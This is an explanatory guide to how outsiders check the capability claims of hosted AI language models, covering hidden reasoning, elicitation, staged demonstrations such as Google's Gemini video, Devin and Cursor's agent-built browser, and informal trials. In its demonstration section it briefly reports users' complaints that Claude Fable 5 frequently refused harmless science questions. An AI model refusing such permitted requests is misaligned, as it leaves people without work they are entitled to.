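# How outsiders check what hosted AI language models can do

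## What a hosted model is and why outsiders' checks are hard

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, how to write replies. What it has learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and inspect how it works. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, keep the weights of their leading models on servers that they or their cloud partners run. Customers send questions to those servers and get answers back. A model offered this way is called a hosted model.

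Employers, investors and governments act on providers' claims about what their hosted models can do. These claims are hard to check because the company has inside access but also an interest in the result, while outsiders without that interest often lack the access (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). Most outside assessments therefore rest on public information and public products. Anything more depends on developers, who decide who gets access to their models and in what form (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes independent evaluation as a practice that still depends on the goodwill of a few firms.

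### The path of one request

Suppose a user pastes a faulty piece of code into a chat app and asks for a repair.

The app puts a system prompt, a block of standing instructions about how the model should behave, before the user's question. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model. That version applies in some chats with web search turned off, and Anthropic leaves the other versions unpublished. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the published set also leaves out Claude Code, Anthropic's product for programmers. So a user of the app often cannot read all the text the model receives.

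A tester can use the API instead of the app. The API is the interface through which a program sends questions to a hosted model and receives answers. Anthropic's updates to its app prompts do not apply there, and testers write their own instructions. This gives them more control, but results from the API may not hold in the app, and vice versa.

Next, the request reaches the provider's servers with the name of a model. A careful tester uses the name of a snapshot, which is one fixed version. Some older short names instead point to whichever dated snapshot is newest. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that the weights behind a given model ID never change. The promise does not cover the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers that screen them, or the sampling logic that picks each next piece of text from the possibilities the model has scored. Changes to these can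 shift behaviour slightly while the name stays the same, and outsiders, who see only the name, have to trust the provider about the rest.

A safety classifier may then stop the request. When this happens with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the API reports the refusal and which classifier caused it, but the customer cannot inspect the classifier. Customers can also set up a fallback, in which another Claude model answers instead. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes both the refusal report and the fallback.

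If the request gets through, a current model usually writes out a chain of thought before it answers, trying and checking different approaches. This is the part outsiders can see least well. No setting on Anthropic's API returns the raw text. Customers can instead get a summary written by a different model, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, but on recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, they have to request it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the time of GPT-5.5, describes much the same policy. Customers can get a summary and a count of the reasoning tokens (word fragments), which may run from a few hundred to tens of thousands on a single problem. Both companies charge for the full hidden text, so a tester can know how much reasoning a repair took but can't read it.

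A model can fix a one-line bug in a single reply, but a larger job needs a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. The model sends a request to open a file, and the scaffold opens it and returns the contents. The model then returns a proposed change, and the scaffold runs the program's tests and returns the errors. This repeats until the tests pass or the budget runs out. Testers who write their own scaffold can see all of it, but the one a company used for a published result may be private, and it can affect the result a good deal. Anthropic reported that earlier Claude models struggled to play the video game Pokémon FireRed even with software that gave them extra tools, while Fable 5 finished the game from screenshots alone.

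*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes the model, which is the trained network and its weights, from the system, which is that network inside an application with its interface, data and safety filters. Outsiders nearly always test a system, although company claims are often about "the model".

### What makes a capability claim testable

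Take the claim "our model can do a junior programmer's work". As it stands, no result could refute it. Any success confirms it, and the company can put any failure down to the wrong settings or an unfair task. It becomes a claim that someone could check once it states eight things, shown here with invented values:

- System: a named snapshot, through the public API, at high reasoning effort, in a published scaffold that can edit files and run tests.
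- Task: 200 bug reports, drawn at random from those that first-year programmers at one firm closed last year.
- Success rule: the repair passes tests that the model could not see, and a senior engineer who does not know who wrote it accepts it.
- Success rate: at least 70% of the reports.
- Number of attempts: one per report. If there are more, the claim also has to state who picks the best attempt, and how.
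- Human help: none once the model has the report.
- Cost: at most $5 and one hour per report.
- Date: the first week of December 2026.

Now 120 successes out of 200 would count against the company. The claim is also narrower, because it covers only bug reports at one firm. A junior programmer also asks colleagues what they meant, notices when a request makes no sense, and learns the codebase over a year. The 70% figure doesn't mean much until somebody applies the same success rule to junior programmers, who would fall below the claimed rate if they managed 60% and be well above it if they managed 95%.

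Researchers often leave these conditions out. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited more than 18,000 papers that test language models. Among those whose full text they could analyse, 18.4% gave the date of the test. Of the full texts on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, though each paper had tested particular models with particular settings. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a capability claim without its settings is a claim about one test configuration. They propose a 13-item reporting checklist, which includes the exact version, the test dates, the reasoning mode and effort, the tools, the scaffold, the prompting and the number of runs. It has no separate item for cost or human help, both of which need to be reported to support a claim about replacing someone's labour.

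Tying a result to a date and a snapshot also limits how long it stays useful. Kalkar and colleagues would apply any finding only to the version and conditions that the evaluator examined, and would have each new version assessed again. That takes a lot of work when providers release models every few months, but without it, anyone relying on an old result has to assume that it still holds for the new version.

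### Three senses of "can"

The success rate and the number of attempts deserve more attention than they usually get, because "a system can do a task" may mean that it can succeed at least once, that it succeeds reliably, or that it succeeds for an ordinary user.

If a system has a 30% chance of fixing a particular bug on each independent attempt, a team that runs it ten times has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of getting at least one working fix. The team can then truthfully announce that the system can fix the bug. But a customer who runs it once has only a 30% chance of getting a working fix, which is too low to leave the system unsupervised.

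Suppose the customer is instead an ordinary subscriber. A safety classifier wrongly flags half of all requests of this kind, and a weaker model, which succeeds 10% of the time, answers those. The subscriber's success rate is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 20%. The same set of weights has produced all three figures, which show that the system can fix the bug, but not reliably, and that it succeeds even less often for the public.

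Which figure matters depends on how hard it is to recognise a good answer. If a computer can check the result, as with a formal mathematical proof, one success in a thousand attempts may be enough. But if a senior engineer has to read ten candidate repairs to find the sound one, achieving the 97% uses up much of the labour the team hoped to save.

The public does not always get everything a model can do. Anthropic released two models with the same capabilities: Claude Fable 5, which has safety classifiers, and Claude Mythos 5, which lacks them and was offered only to participants in a restricted programme. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which also sells access to Fable 5, warned its customers that the model refused materially more often than earlier Claude models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that users complained of frequent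 fallbacks and refusals on harmless science questions, a high price, and exclusion from most subscription plans, which left subscribers on those plans unable to use the model at all.

### Why a failed test proves less than a passed one

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. It covers the wording of the prompt, the tools and scaffold, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts and the computing budget. If testers do it badly, their results reflect their own set-up as much as the model.

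Gringras and Salahshoor report that METR, an independent testing organisation, found that differences in elicitation changed results on some multi-step tasks more than differences between model versions did. They also sketch how the losses might add up. They start with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and apply nine downgrades to arrive at 9.9%. The drop is only illustrative, because six of the nine steps are estimates. The three that rest on direct measurements also swap in an older model, so settings alone would not account for the whole drop.

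When a test is set up carelessly, a pass is much stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack some ability. In this set-up, a model that has the ability passes 40% of the time, and one that lacks it passes by luck 1% of the time. A pass then raises the tester's confidence that the model has the ability from 50% to about 98%, but a failure lowers it only to about 38%, because a capable model would also fail more often than not. If better elicitation raised the capable model's pass rate to 95%, a failure would lower the tester's confidence to about 5%. How much a failure counts therefore depends on how well the tester can show that a capable model would have passed under the same conditions.

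Outsiders are badly placed to show what a hosted model cannot do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the guardrails on a public product can hide how capable the underlying model is, and that limits on the number of requests can keep a sample too small to support a conclusion. Access to the chain of thought would help a tester distinguish a refusal or a low-effort attempt from real inability, but the public interfaces of Anthropic and OpenAI provide only a summary of it.

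A pass is strong evidence only if an incapable model almost never passes, as the 1% figure assumes. If the answers may have been in the training data, or if someone helped the model during the test, an incapable model's chance of passing might be 20%, and a pass would then raise the tester's confidence only to 67%. Even a genuine pass shows only that the system can do the task at least once.

### Who is doing the testing

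Other industries classify product testing by who does it. *Conformity Assessment Basics*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines the first party as the supplier, the second as the purchaser or user, and the third as independent of both, with no interest in dealings between them. An AI company that tests its own model does first-party testing, and the scores it publishes are self-reported. A customer that tries the model on its own work before buying does second-party testing. The trading firm IMC did this with Fable 5, using its own trading-analysis tests, and Anthropic quoted the favourable result in its launch announcement. Readers of such announcements see only the customer results that the seller chose to quote. Organisations such as METR, which neither make the model nor buy it for their own use, do third-party testing.

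AI researchers often define these terms differently. *FLARE-AI* (2026), for instance, uses "second-party" for testers under contract to the developer and counts only testers without such a contract as third parties. By NIST's definition, a contractor is not a second party, because it is not the customer, though its fee may cast doubt on its independence. NIST's definition is more useful because it lets us examine separately who pays the tester. That question comes up often, as Kalkar and colleagues observe that outside evaluators typically do their work because a company has invited or hired them.

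Outsiders can get several kinds of evidence about a model, listed here roughly from least access to most. In a demonstration, the company shows its model working on tasks the company chose. Outsiders who use the model themselves can ask their own questions and see every answer. A measured test fixes the tasks, the success rule and the number of attempts in advance, and produces a success rate. With deeper access, outsiders also get things the public product withholds, such as the raw chain of thought, a version without safety classifiers, or the model's internal signals. In embedded work, which Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026, outside testers work inside the company with some of the access its staff have.

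## Judging demonstrations, videos and published transcripts

Most people first see a new model in a company's video, in a stage show or in a conversation that somebody has posted. These are curated demonstrations, which means that the presenter chose the tasks, the attempts shown or the editing. Viewers can't put their own questions to the model, so they have to work out what the presenter decided beforehand. Six questions help:

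1. Who chose the task? A presenter who knows the model will pick something it does well. A task from a stranger is better evidence.
2. How many attempts did the presenter make, and who picked the one on show?
3. What did the presenter cut? Cuts can remove waiting time, wrong answers and corrections.
4. What did the model really receive as input? The audience may be watching a film while the model gets three photographs and a typed hint.
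5. What did a person do? Help includes selecting images, writing worked examples, restarting a stuck run and repairing the result.
6. Are the exact prompts public? If they are, anyone with access to the model can try them again.

When a presenter leaves one of these questions unanswered, it is safer to assume the less flattering answer, because a presenter with a better one would usually have published it.

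### Google's Gemini video

On 6 December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini models with a video called "Hands-on with Gemini". Viewers heard a person chatting with the model and saw a pair of hands draw, gesture and move objects. *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* (Robison, 2023) describes how a squiggly line gradually became a duck while the model, apparently in real time, recognised each stage and offered facts about ducks. In other scenes the model seemed to recognise a game of rock, paper, scissors from silent gestures and to follow a ball hidden under moving cups.

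The conversation shown in Google's Gemini video never took place. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson called the video "a feat in spin" in *Google's Gemini looks remarkable, but it's still behind OpenAI*. A Google spokesperson told Olson that the team had filmed the hands first, then prompted Gemini with still frames from the footage and typed text. Researchers picked the best interactions and edited them together with a synthetic voice, according to Assembly's *Google Faces Backlash for Fabricating AI Interactivity*.

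*How it's Made* (Chen, 2023) published many of the real prompts on Google's developer blog the day the video came out. They show that the model's task was very different from the one in the video, where a hand makes a series of gestures and the model quickly names the game. In Chen's account, the model first received the hand positions as separate pictures, and it described the fist as "A person knocking on a wooden door." It named the game only after it received all three pictures together with the typed question "What do you think I'm doing? Hint: it's a game." A person had therefore already picked out the three relevant frames and told the model that they showed a game.

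The cup game needed more preparation. Chen's prompt numbered the three positions and worked through two swaps, showing pictures, the numbers of the cups that moved and the resulting state, such as "empty, ball, empty". Gemini then saw pictures of a third swap and continued the pattern correctly. This took real reasoning, since the model had to read an unfamiliar swap from the images and update the position of the ball, but it is much easier than watching a shuffle. Chen also admitted that the model did not always get the game right and sometimes made mistakes when two empty cups were swapped, but the post gives no success rate. For another puzzle, a secret message hidden in a picture, Chen wrote only that the team had "gotten Gemini to solve it", without giving the number of tries or the answer.

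Google did disclose some of the editing. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry*, recorded where the notices were. Text at the start of the video read "Sequences shortened throughout". The expandable description below it added that "latency has been reduced and Gemini outputs have been shortened for brevity", next to a link to Chen's post. A viewer who read both notices would have known to expect slower and longer answers. Google did not mention in either notice that the model had received still pictures and typed text instead of film and speech.

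Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the video by saying that "All the prompts and the model responses are real", Robison reported. Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said the video illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like" and that the team had made it to inspire developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*. TechCrunch accepted that Gemini seemed to have produced the responses, but concluded that the video misled viewers about the model's speed, its accuracy and the basic way of interacting with it.

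One reader of Tom's Hardware defended the demonstration better than Google did. The reader argued that the model still did the reasoning, and that the team had only removed the steps that turn speech into text and film into pictures, to make the demonstration more reliable. This is fair for the speech but less so for the pictures, because noticing which moments matter is a large part of following a shuffle. The defence also doesn't cover the hint or the worked examples, which gave the model information that viewers did not know it had.

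The public could not settle the argument by trying the model, because the researchers had used Gemini Ultra, the largest version, which Google did not plan to release until the following year. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, ran on the weaker Gemini Pro.

The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for US advertising, later examined whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responded to voice and video, and how fast. BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024) announced that Google had agreed to unlist the standalone video but keep showing it alongside the blog post. The division did not rule on the claims. According to Kelley Drye, the division was not concerned that people who saw the video with the post would be misled.

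### The arithmetic of selected attempts

In the post, Chen answers the questions about inputs and prompts fairly well but does not say how many attempts the researchers made before picking the best ones. Without that number, nobody can estimate how reliable the model was.

The calculation is the same as for the team that ran its system ten times to fix a bug. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A presenter who privately records 50 attempts by a model with a 5% success rate therefore has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of getting at least one clip of the model succeeding.

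Here is how many attempts different models would need for at least a 92% chance of one good take:

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 252 |
| 5% | 50 |
| 20% | 12 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 92% | 1 |

A presenter who made one attempt and a presenter who picked the best of 50 could publish the same clip. Suppose a viewer thinks a model is equally likely to be reliable, with a 95% success rate, or unreliable, with a 5% success rate. If the presenter committed in advance to showing a single attempt and it succeeded, she should now be 95% confident that the model is reliable. If the presenter showed the best of 50, she should be only 52% confident, because an unreliable model would also be very likely to succeed at least once in 50 attempts. If she doesn't know how many attempts the presenter made, her confidence should be somewhere between these figures, depending mostly on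 her guess about how the presenter chose the clip.

Editing can hide even more failures when a video has several scenes. If a model has a 5% success rate on each of six tasks, a presenter who films the tasks separately, with 50 attempts at each, has about a 62% chance of getting a good take of all six. The chance that the model does all six in one continuous run at the first try is about one in 64 million. A model with a 95% success rate would manage the continuous run 74% of the time. A long recording without cuts is much better evidence of reliability than a montage of the same tasks, unless the presenter recorded dozens of long runs and discarded the bad ones.

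Real attempts are not quite independent. A presenter who sees a failure will often reword the prompt, which makes the next attempt more likely to succeed, and may also switch to another task or another private version of the model. The presenter may have found the prompt in the final clip only after a long search, and an ordinary user who words the request differently would do worse.

### Devin and the freelance job

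Presenters can also choose which tasks to show, and the task they film may not be the one they claim the model can do. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition launched Devin, a coding agent (a model in software that lets it work through many steps on its own). Wu (2024) wrote in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* that Devin could carry out "complex engineering tasks requiring thousands of decisions". One demonstration featured jobs from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers.

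In April, Carl Brown, a software engineer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, published a reconstruction of the Upwork example. Brown said the filmed work did not match the job. Futurism's *Blame Devin* quotes Brown as saying that Devin's output was "kind of impressive" on its own, but not compared with what an Upwork job should have involved. Cognition had also said that viewers would watch Devin get paid for doing work, which Brown called "just a lie". Brown also found that Devin took far longer than a human programmer would have.

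A freelance job succeeds when the client accepts the work and pays for it. Viewers can easily mistake footage of an agent opening files, running commands and fixing errors for evidence that it finished the job. Brown avoids this mistake by first establishing what the client needed, then checking whether the agent delivered it. Anyone who knows the trade can do this without access to the model.

Independent researchers later gave Devin 20 coding tasks, and it completed three, according to ITPro's *The world's first AI software engineer isn't living up to expectations*. They used different tasks and ran the trial the year after the launch, so the result does not measure the performance Cognition filmed. Still, a system with a low success rate can produce a good demonstration. If Devin had a 15% chance of completing each of 15 similar jobs, Cognition would have had a 91% chance of at least one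 success to show.

### The browser that "kind of works"

A dispute in January 2026 went better for the company because outsiders could obtain what the agents had made. Cursor, which sells coding software, announced that hundreds of agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, had spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch and had written more than a million lines of code. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, posted that the browser "kind of works", and the post drew over 6 million views (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

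Cursor published the code along with a short video, so other programmers could check the result without access to the agents. Two days later, a developer writing as embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the code did not compile, meaning that a computer could not turn it into a working program. Trying to compile it produced 34 errors. None of the 100 most recent saved versions compiled cleanly either, and Cursor had not identified a working version or explained how to build one. The developer proposed that anyone who claims to have built a browser should at least have one that compiles and can display a simple web page.

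Cursor then added instructions. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Simon Willison (2026) reports that he followed them on 19 January and got a working browser. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from unstyled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. Willison's own site was legible, but a stray quotation mark appeared several times. He found the browser very impressive, and he took the glitches as a sign that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing browser engine.

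Both checks are sound, but embedding-shapes went too far in suggesting that the browser had never compiled. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview that Willison (2026) published on 23 January, the engineer behind the project explained that he had let the agents save work with small errors because making every version compile would have slowed them all down. At the peak they saved thousands of versions an hour, so 100 consecutive versions, out of nearly 30,000 in the whole project, might cover only a few minutes. Willison's success came after Cursor had fixed the problems, so it does not show that a working version existed when Cursor made its announcement.

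The interview also clarifies what people did. The headline of Goldman's article describes the week as having "no human help", and Lin confirmed that once a run had begun, people could stop it but not steer it. But Lin had picked the project, written the instructions and taught the agents to compare screenshots of their work with a reference image. The research lasted about three weeks, and the run of about a week was close to the longest of several.

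The claim that the browser was built "from scratch" also needs qualifying. The agents used existing libraries, including one that lays out parts of a page, and Lin admitted that the instructions had never specified how much they should write themselves. JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, did not work yet, and one of the agents had switched it off. The result was narrower than claimed but still notable for January 2026. After considerable human preparation, agents worked without steering for about a week and produced a browser, partly from existing components, that could display some real pages legibly.

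### Reading a published transcript

A transcript can look more trustworthy than a video because it seems to include every word. In June 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine published a conversation with LaMDA, a chat model Google was then using internally, to argue that people should take seriously the idea that it was sentient. Sentience is not a capability in the sense used here, and a transcript could not establish it anyway, but *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022) is useful because it describes in unusual detail how the conversation was edited.

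The interview with LaMDA combines nine conversations, though it reads as one. Lemoine held four of them on 28 March 2022, and a colleague held the other five two days later. The two cut the material for length and reordered some exchanges. They also reworded some of their own questions and marked those as edited. LaMDA's answers are verbatim, except that the two sometimes joined pieces separated by a prompt such as "go on" into a single answer. The short note at the start of Lemoine's public version mentions the joined sessions and the edited questions, but not the reordering.

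Editing only the questions in a transcript can still change what the answers appear to show. Near the start of the LaMDA transcript, Lemoine says he assumes LaMDA would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, and asks whether that is true. It replies "Absolutely". Nearly all the content of that exchange is in the question, which is marked as edited. Readers outside Google could not see what Lemoine originally typed, although colleagues with access to the company's logs could look it up.

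Even the unedited questions were leading. Lemoine told the model that the purpose of the conversation was to convince more engineers that it was a person. A language model tends to continue in the direction its input suggests, so a sceptical interviewer might have got a very different transcript from the same system. Lemoine and the colleague also reported that LaMDA's personality could vary from one conversation to the next. They did not know exactly which model had answered, because the chat page hid it.

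A transcript like this supports modest claims about ability, such as that LaMDA could write a coherent fable on request and discuss the themes of *Les Misérables*. Its statements about itself are less reliable. Lemoine mentions in the interview that it often described experiences it could not have had, such as being in a classroom. Work that readers can check is better evidence of capability than the model's own account of what it can do, which deserves little weight.

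### What each format rules out

A live demonstration on stage is unedited and can fail in public. At Meta's Connect conference in 2025, a cook asked the AI in the company's smart glasses for help with a steak sauce, and the assistant skipped ahead several steps. Engadget's *Meta CTO explains the cause of its embarrassing smart glasses demo failures* reported that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, later called this a failure of the demonstration and not of the product. According to Futurism, Bosworth said that the cook's spoken command had started the assistant on every pair of glasses in the building. The traffic overwhelmed the development server to which Meta had routed it. The problem had not come up in rehearsal, when there were fewer glasses in the room.

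Outsiders can't easily check that explanation, but it shows how much preparation lies behind a live demonstration. The presenters had rehearsed the task and run it on a special server. The audience would not have learned about the rehearsal or the server if the sauce had gone well.

| Format | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Edited video | That the model can never produce such outputs, if the outputs are genuine | Number of attempts, cuts, speed, real inputs, human help |
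| Live stage demonstration | Cuts, and picking the best take afterwards | Rehearsal, prompts tuned in advance, special servers, help off stage |
| Unedited recording | Cuts and changes of speed within the run | Choice among several recordings, earlier preparation, help off screen |
| Full transcript with all attached files | Reworded questions, missing answers and hidden hints within that conversation | Choice among several conversations, speed, and forgery until someone repeats the prompts |

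No format in the table shows how many attempts the presenter discarded, so viewers have to rely on the presenter to tell them. An audience can avoid this problem by setting the task on the spot, which gives the presenter no chance to practise. Publishing an unedited recording with the full transcript lets viewers see both the timing and the inputs.

### What demonstrations are good for

Demonstrations can still settle some arguments quickly. If people say that no AI system can do a certain thing, one genuine success proves them wrong, however many failures came before it. Earlier in January 2026, Willison had predicted that somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029. After running Cursor's browser, he wrote that he might have been off by three years. A success rate would have added little, because the question was whether building one this way was possible yet.

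Demonstrations can also cover tasks that nobody has written a test for. Bill Chen, an OpenAI engineer who evaluates how the company's models behave in real use, told Goldman that people were excited because the browser was a practical example rather than another benchmark score. The browser project also revealed behaviour that a fixed set of questions would probably have missed. One agent needed a JavaScript engine that other agents had not finished, so it used an existing one as a temporary substitute instead of waiting. Lin learned from cases like this that the instructions had to specify which parts the agents should write themselves.

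Even the Gemini video had some value of this kind once the prompts were public. In his post, Alexander Chen showed developers how to build a geography game in which the player answers by pointing at a map, and how to turn a drawing of a band under a palm tree into a search for reggae. He also encouraged readers to change the order of the cup swaps and see how the model did. They could do this once Google opened Gemini in its free developer tool.

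## Trying the model yourself and pooling public votes

Once a company opens a model to the public, people can choose their own questions, reword them, repeat them and see every failure, which a presenter might not show. For instance, anyone with access to Gemini could have estimated its success rate at the cup game, which Chen's post left out, by trying 30 new shuffles and counting the correct answers.

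People who try a model themselves don't have to rely on a presenter's choice of examples, but they still choose what to ask, and they tend to publish the most striking answers. This selection complicated two disputes over GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020.

### GPT-3 and the cranberry juice

GPT-3 continued whatever text a user gave it. Gary Marcus, an entrepreneur and former psychology professor, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wanted to know whether its continuations showed common sense. OpenAI repeatedly put off their requests for research access while giving access to journalists, so Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague who already had access, ran their prompts.

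In August 2020, *GPT-3, Bloviator* in MIT Technology Review presented six of the results, all failures. In one prompt, a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." When another prompt described a lawyer with stained suit trousers, GPT-3 had the lawyer wear a bathing suit to court. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 had little understanding of what its words meant.

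Marcus and Davis also put their full record online, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). It lists 157 tests, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but they called these totals "essentially meaningless". They had designed the questions to be hard, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped every question the game answered sensibly, without keeping a record of those. The 45% success rate is therefore a poor guide to how often GPT-3 would succeed on everyday questions. The six published failures still show that it could get simple things badly wrong.

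The record also shows why one answer per question is too few. Summers-Stay ran most prompts twice, once with randomness turned off and once with some randomness. When the drinker in the prompt added bleach to the juice, GPT-3 wrote on the first run that the person ended up in hospital. On the second run, it wrote that the person took another gulp and found it tasted fine.

Marcus and Davis expected critics to object to their wording, so they tried another version. They told GPT-3 that some mixtures were dangerous and others fine, then asked it to choose between "dangerous" and "safe" for the grape juice. It chose "safe". They argued that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. In defense of GPT-3, *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* put some of Marcus's older questions to it in an imagined conversation with the physicist Stephen Hawking, and reported that it handled all of them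 well. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, also defending the model, argued that a tester can prove that GPT-3 knows how to do something but not that it doesn't, because a slightly different prompt may get a much better result.

Both sides have a point, because they mean different things by "can". The defenders asked whether GPT-3 could succeed at least once, while Marcus and Davis asked whether an ordinary user could rely on it. But the reworded juice question is weak evidence even for the defenders, because it offers only two options, and a model that knows nothing about juice would guess right half the time. A better test would also ask the bleach question in the same form, to catch a model that calls everything safe.

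In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander put the six published prompts to a newer version of GPT-3, which got four right, one wrong and one doubtful. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that a retest of old failures can detect only improvement. They were right, because even an unchanged model that gets each question right half the time, at random, should be expected to get three right when retested on six of its failures.

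Davis and Marcus then ran 80 of the original prompts on the newer version and counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate had risen from 45% to 50%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in samples of this size. Some answers had got worse. In 2020 GPT-3 correctly answered that seven frogs were on a log after two of six left and three joined, but in 2022 it answered five. Davis and Marcus noticed that the newer version gave far fewer bizarre answers, an improvement that their strict grading mostly didn't capture.

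### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

Also in 2022, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender published GPT-3's answers to questions that made no sense. For example, they asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time. GPT-3 gave confident answers, and Hofstadter concluded that it was clueless.

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, in *Large Language models and the reverse turing test* (2022), repeated some of the questions with two different introductions. He first told GPT-3 only that it was a highly intelligent question-answering bot. It dated the bridge's second trip to 1978 and gave a world record for walking across the English Channel. He then added a line telling it to answer "Nonsense" to nonsensical questions. GPT-3 answered "Nonsense" to both questions, and still correctly placed the 1992 Olympics in Barcelona.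 Sejnowski suggested that a language model may act as a mirror, and seem more intelligent when it is questioned more intelligently.

A similar experiment had appeared slightly earlier on the forum LessWrong. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* reported that GPT-3 could reliably tell sense from nonsense once it was told to answer "yo be real" to nonsensical questions. In a reply to that post, Davis (2022) suspected that the instruction led GPT-3 to reject anything unusual, even if it made sense. He told it to answer, say that it didn't know, or say "yo be real" if the question was nonsense. It rejected some meaningful questions, such as whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. It also said that it didn't know whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis judged its performance better than chance but not reliable.

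A commenter on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* explained why such an instruction makes the task easier. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so a model might start with a probability of 1 in 10,000 that a given question is nonsense. A warning that some questions are nonsense might raise this to 1 in 3. Suppose the model calls a question nonsense once the probability reaches 80%. Without the warning, the question's wording has to be about 40,000 times more likely in a nonsense question than in a sensible one. With the warning, it has to be only 8 times more likely, so crude clues such as an odd pair of words might be enough. The starting probabilities are guesses, but similar ones would also produce a large gap.

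Sejnowski's result therefore undermines Hofstadter's conclusion but does not establish the opposite, because one sensible question among the nonsense is too few to show that GPT-3 could tell sensible questions from nonsensical ones. Commenters on the same post later reported that ChatGPT got Hofstadter's examples right.

### How to run an informal trial

A few precautions would have prevented most of these arguments, and they cost a careful user perhaps an afternoon:

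1. Write the questions before you start, along with what you will accept as a right answer. Take them from work you actually need done, and don't drop the ones the model finds easy.
2. Include questions whose answers you know, and pair them so that one stock reply can't get both right. Ask about bleach as well as grape juice.
3. Write at least two wordings of each question. One should be how you would naturally ask, and another should explain the task fully and allow "I don't know" as an answer.
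4. Ask each version several times, in a new chat each time. One LessWrong commenter who repeatedly asked GPT-3 for the great-grandparents of US president Warren Harding got several different sets of names and one "yo be real". Another pointed out that a bad answer early in a chat makes further bad answers more likely, because the model continues in the same vein.
5. Turn off memory, the feature that lets some chat apps use what they have stored from your earlier conversations. Otherwise the model may draw on hints you gave it last week. Note whether web search and other tools were on.
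6. Log everything, including the date, the settings, the full prompts and the runs you would rather forget. Record the model's name too, although the name on the screen does not always settle which model answered.
7. Give the same questions to a second model, and have someone hide which answers came from which before you grade them.

Anyone who wants to automate a trial or publish the results should also read the provider's terms of service, which may restrict both.

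### What twenty successes show

A model that answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly may still fail fairly often. A model that fails 14% of the time would get through 20 questions without a mistake in about one trial out of 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). So at 95% confidence, a perfect score on 20 questions rules out only failure rates above about 14%.

After n successes and no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is fairly large.

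| Successes without a failure | Highest failure rate still allowed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

One failure in 20 raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 14% to 22%. Even a 14% failure rate is tolerable for someone who checks every answer anyway, but not for a firm that plans to send out thousands of unchecked letters.

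The calculation assumes that the questions are a random sample of the work the tester cares about and that each result is independent. Asking one question 20 times shows how reliably the model answers that question but reveals very little about how it answers others.

Comparing models takes even more data. Suppose two models each get two-thirds of all questions right. If their results are independent, their scores on a 20-question trial will differ by three or more about 40% of the time, so a lead of 15 to 12 is a weak reason to switch models.

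### How public votes become ratings

One person can't easily ask thousands of questions, but a website can collect them from the public. The best-known site of this kind is Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million monthly users and more than 82 million votes so far.

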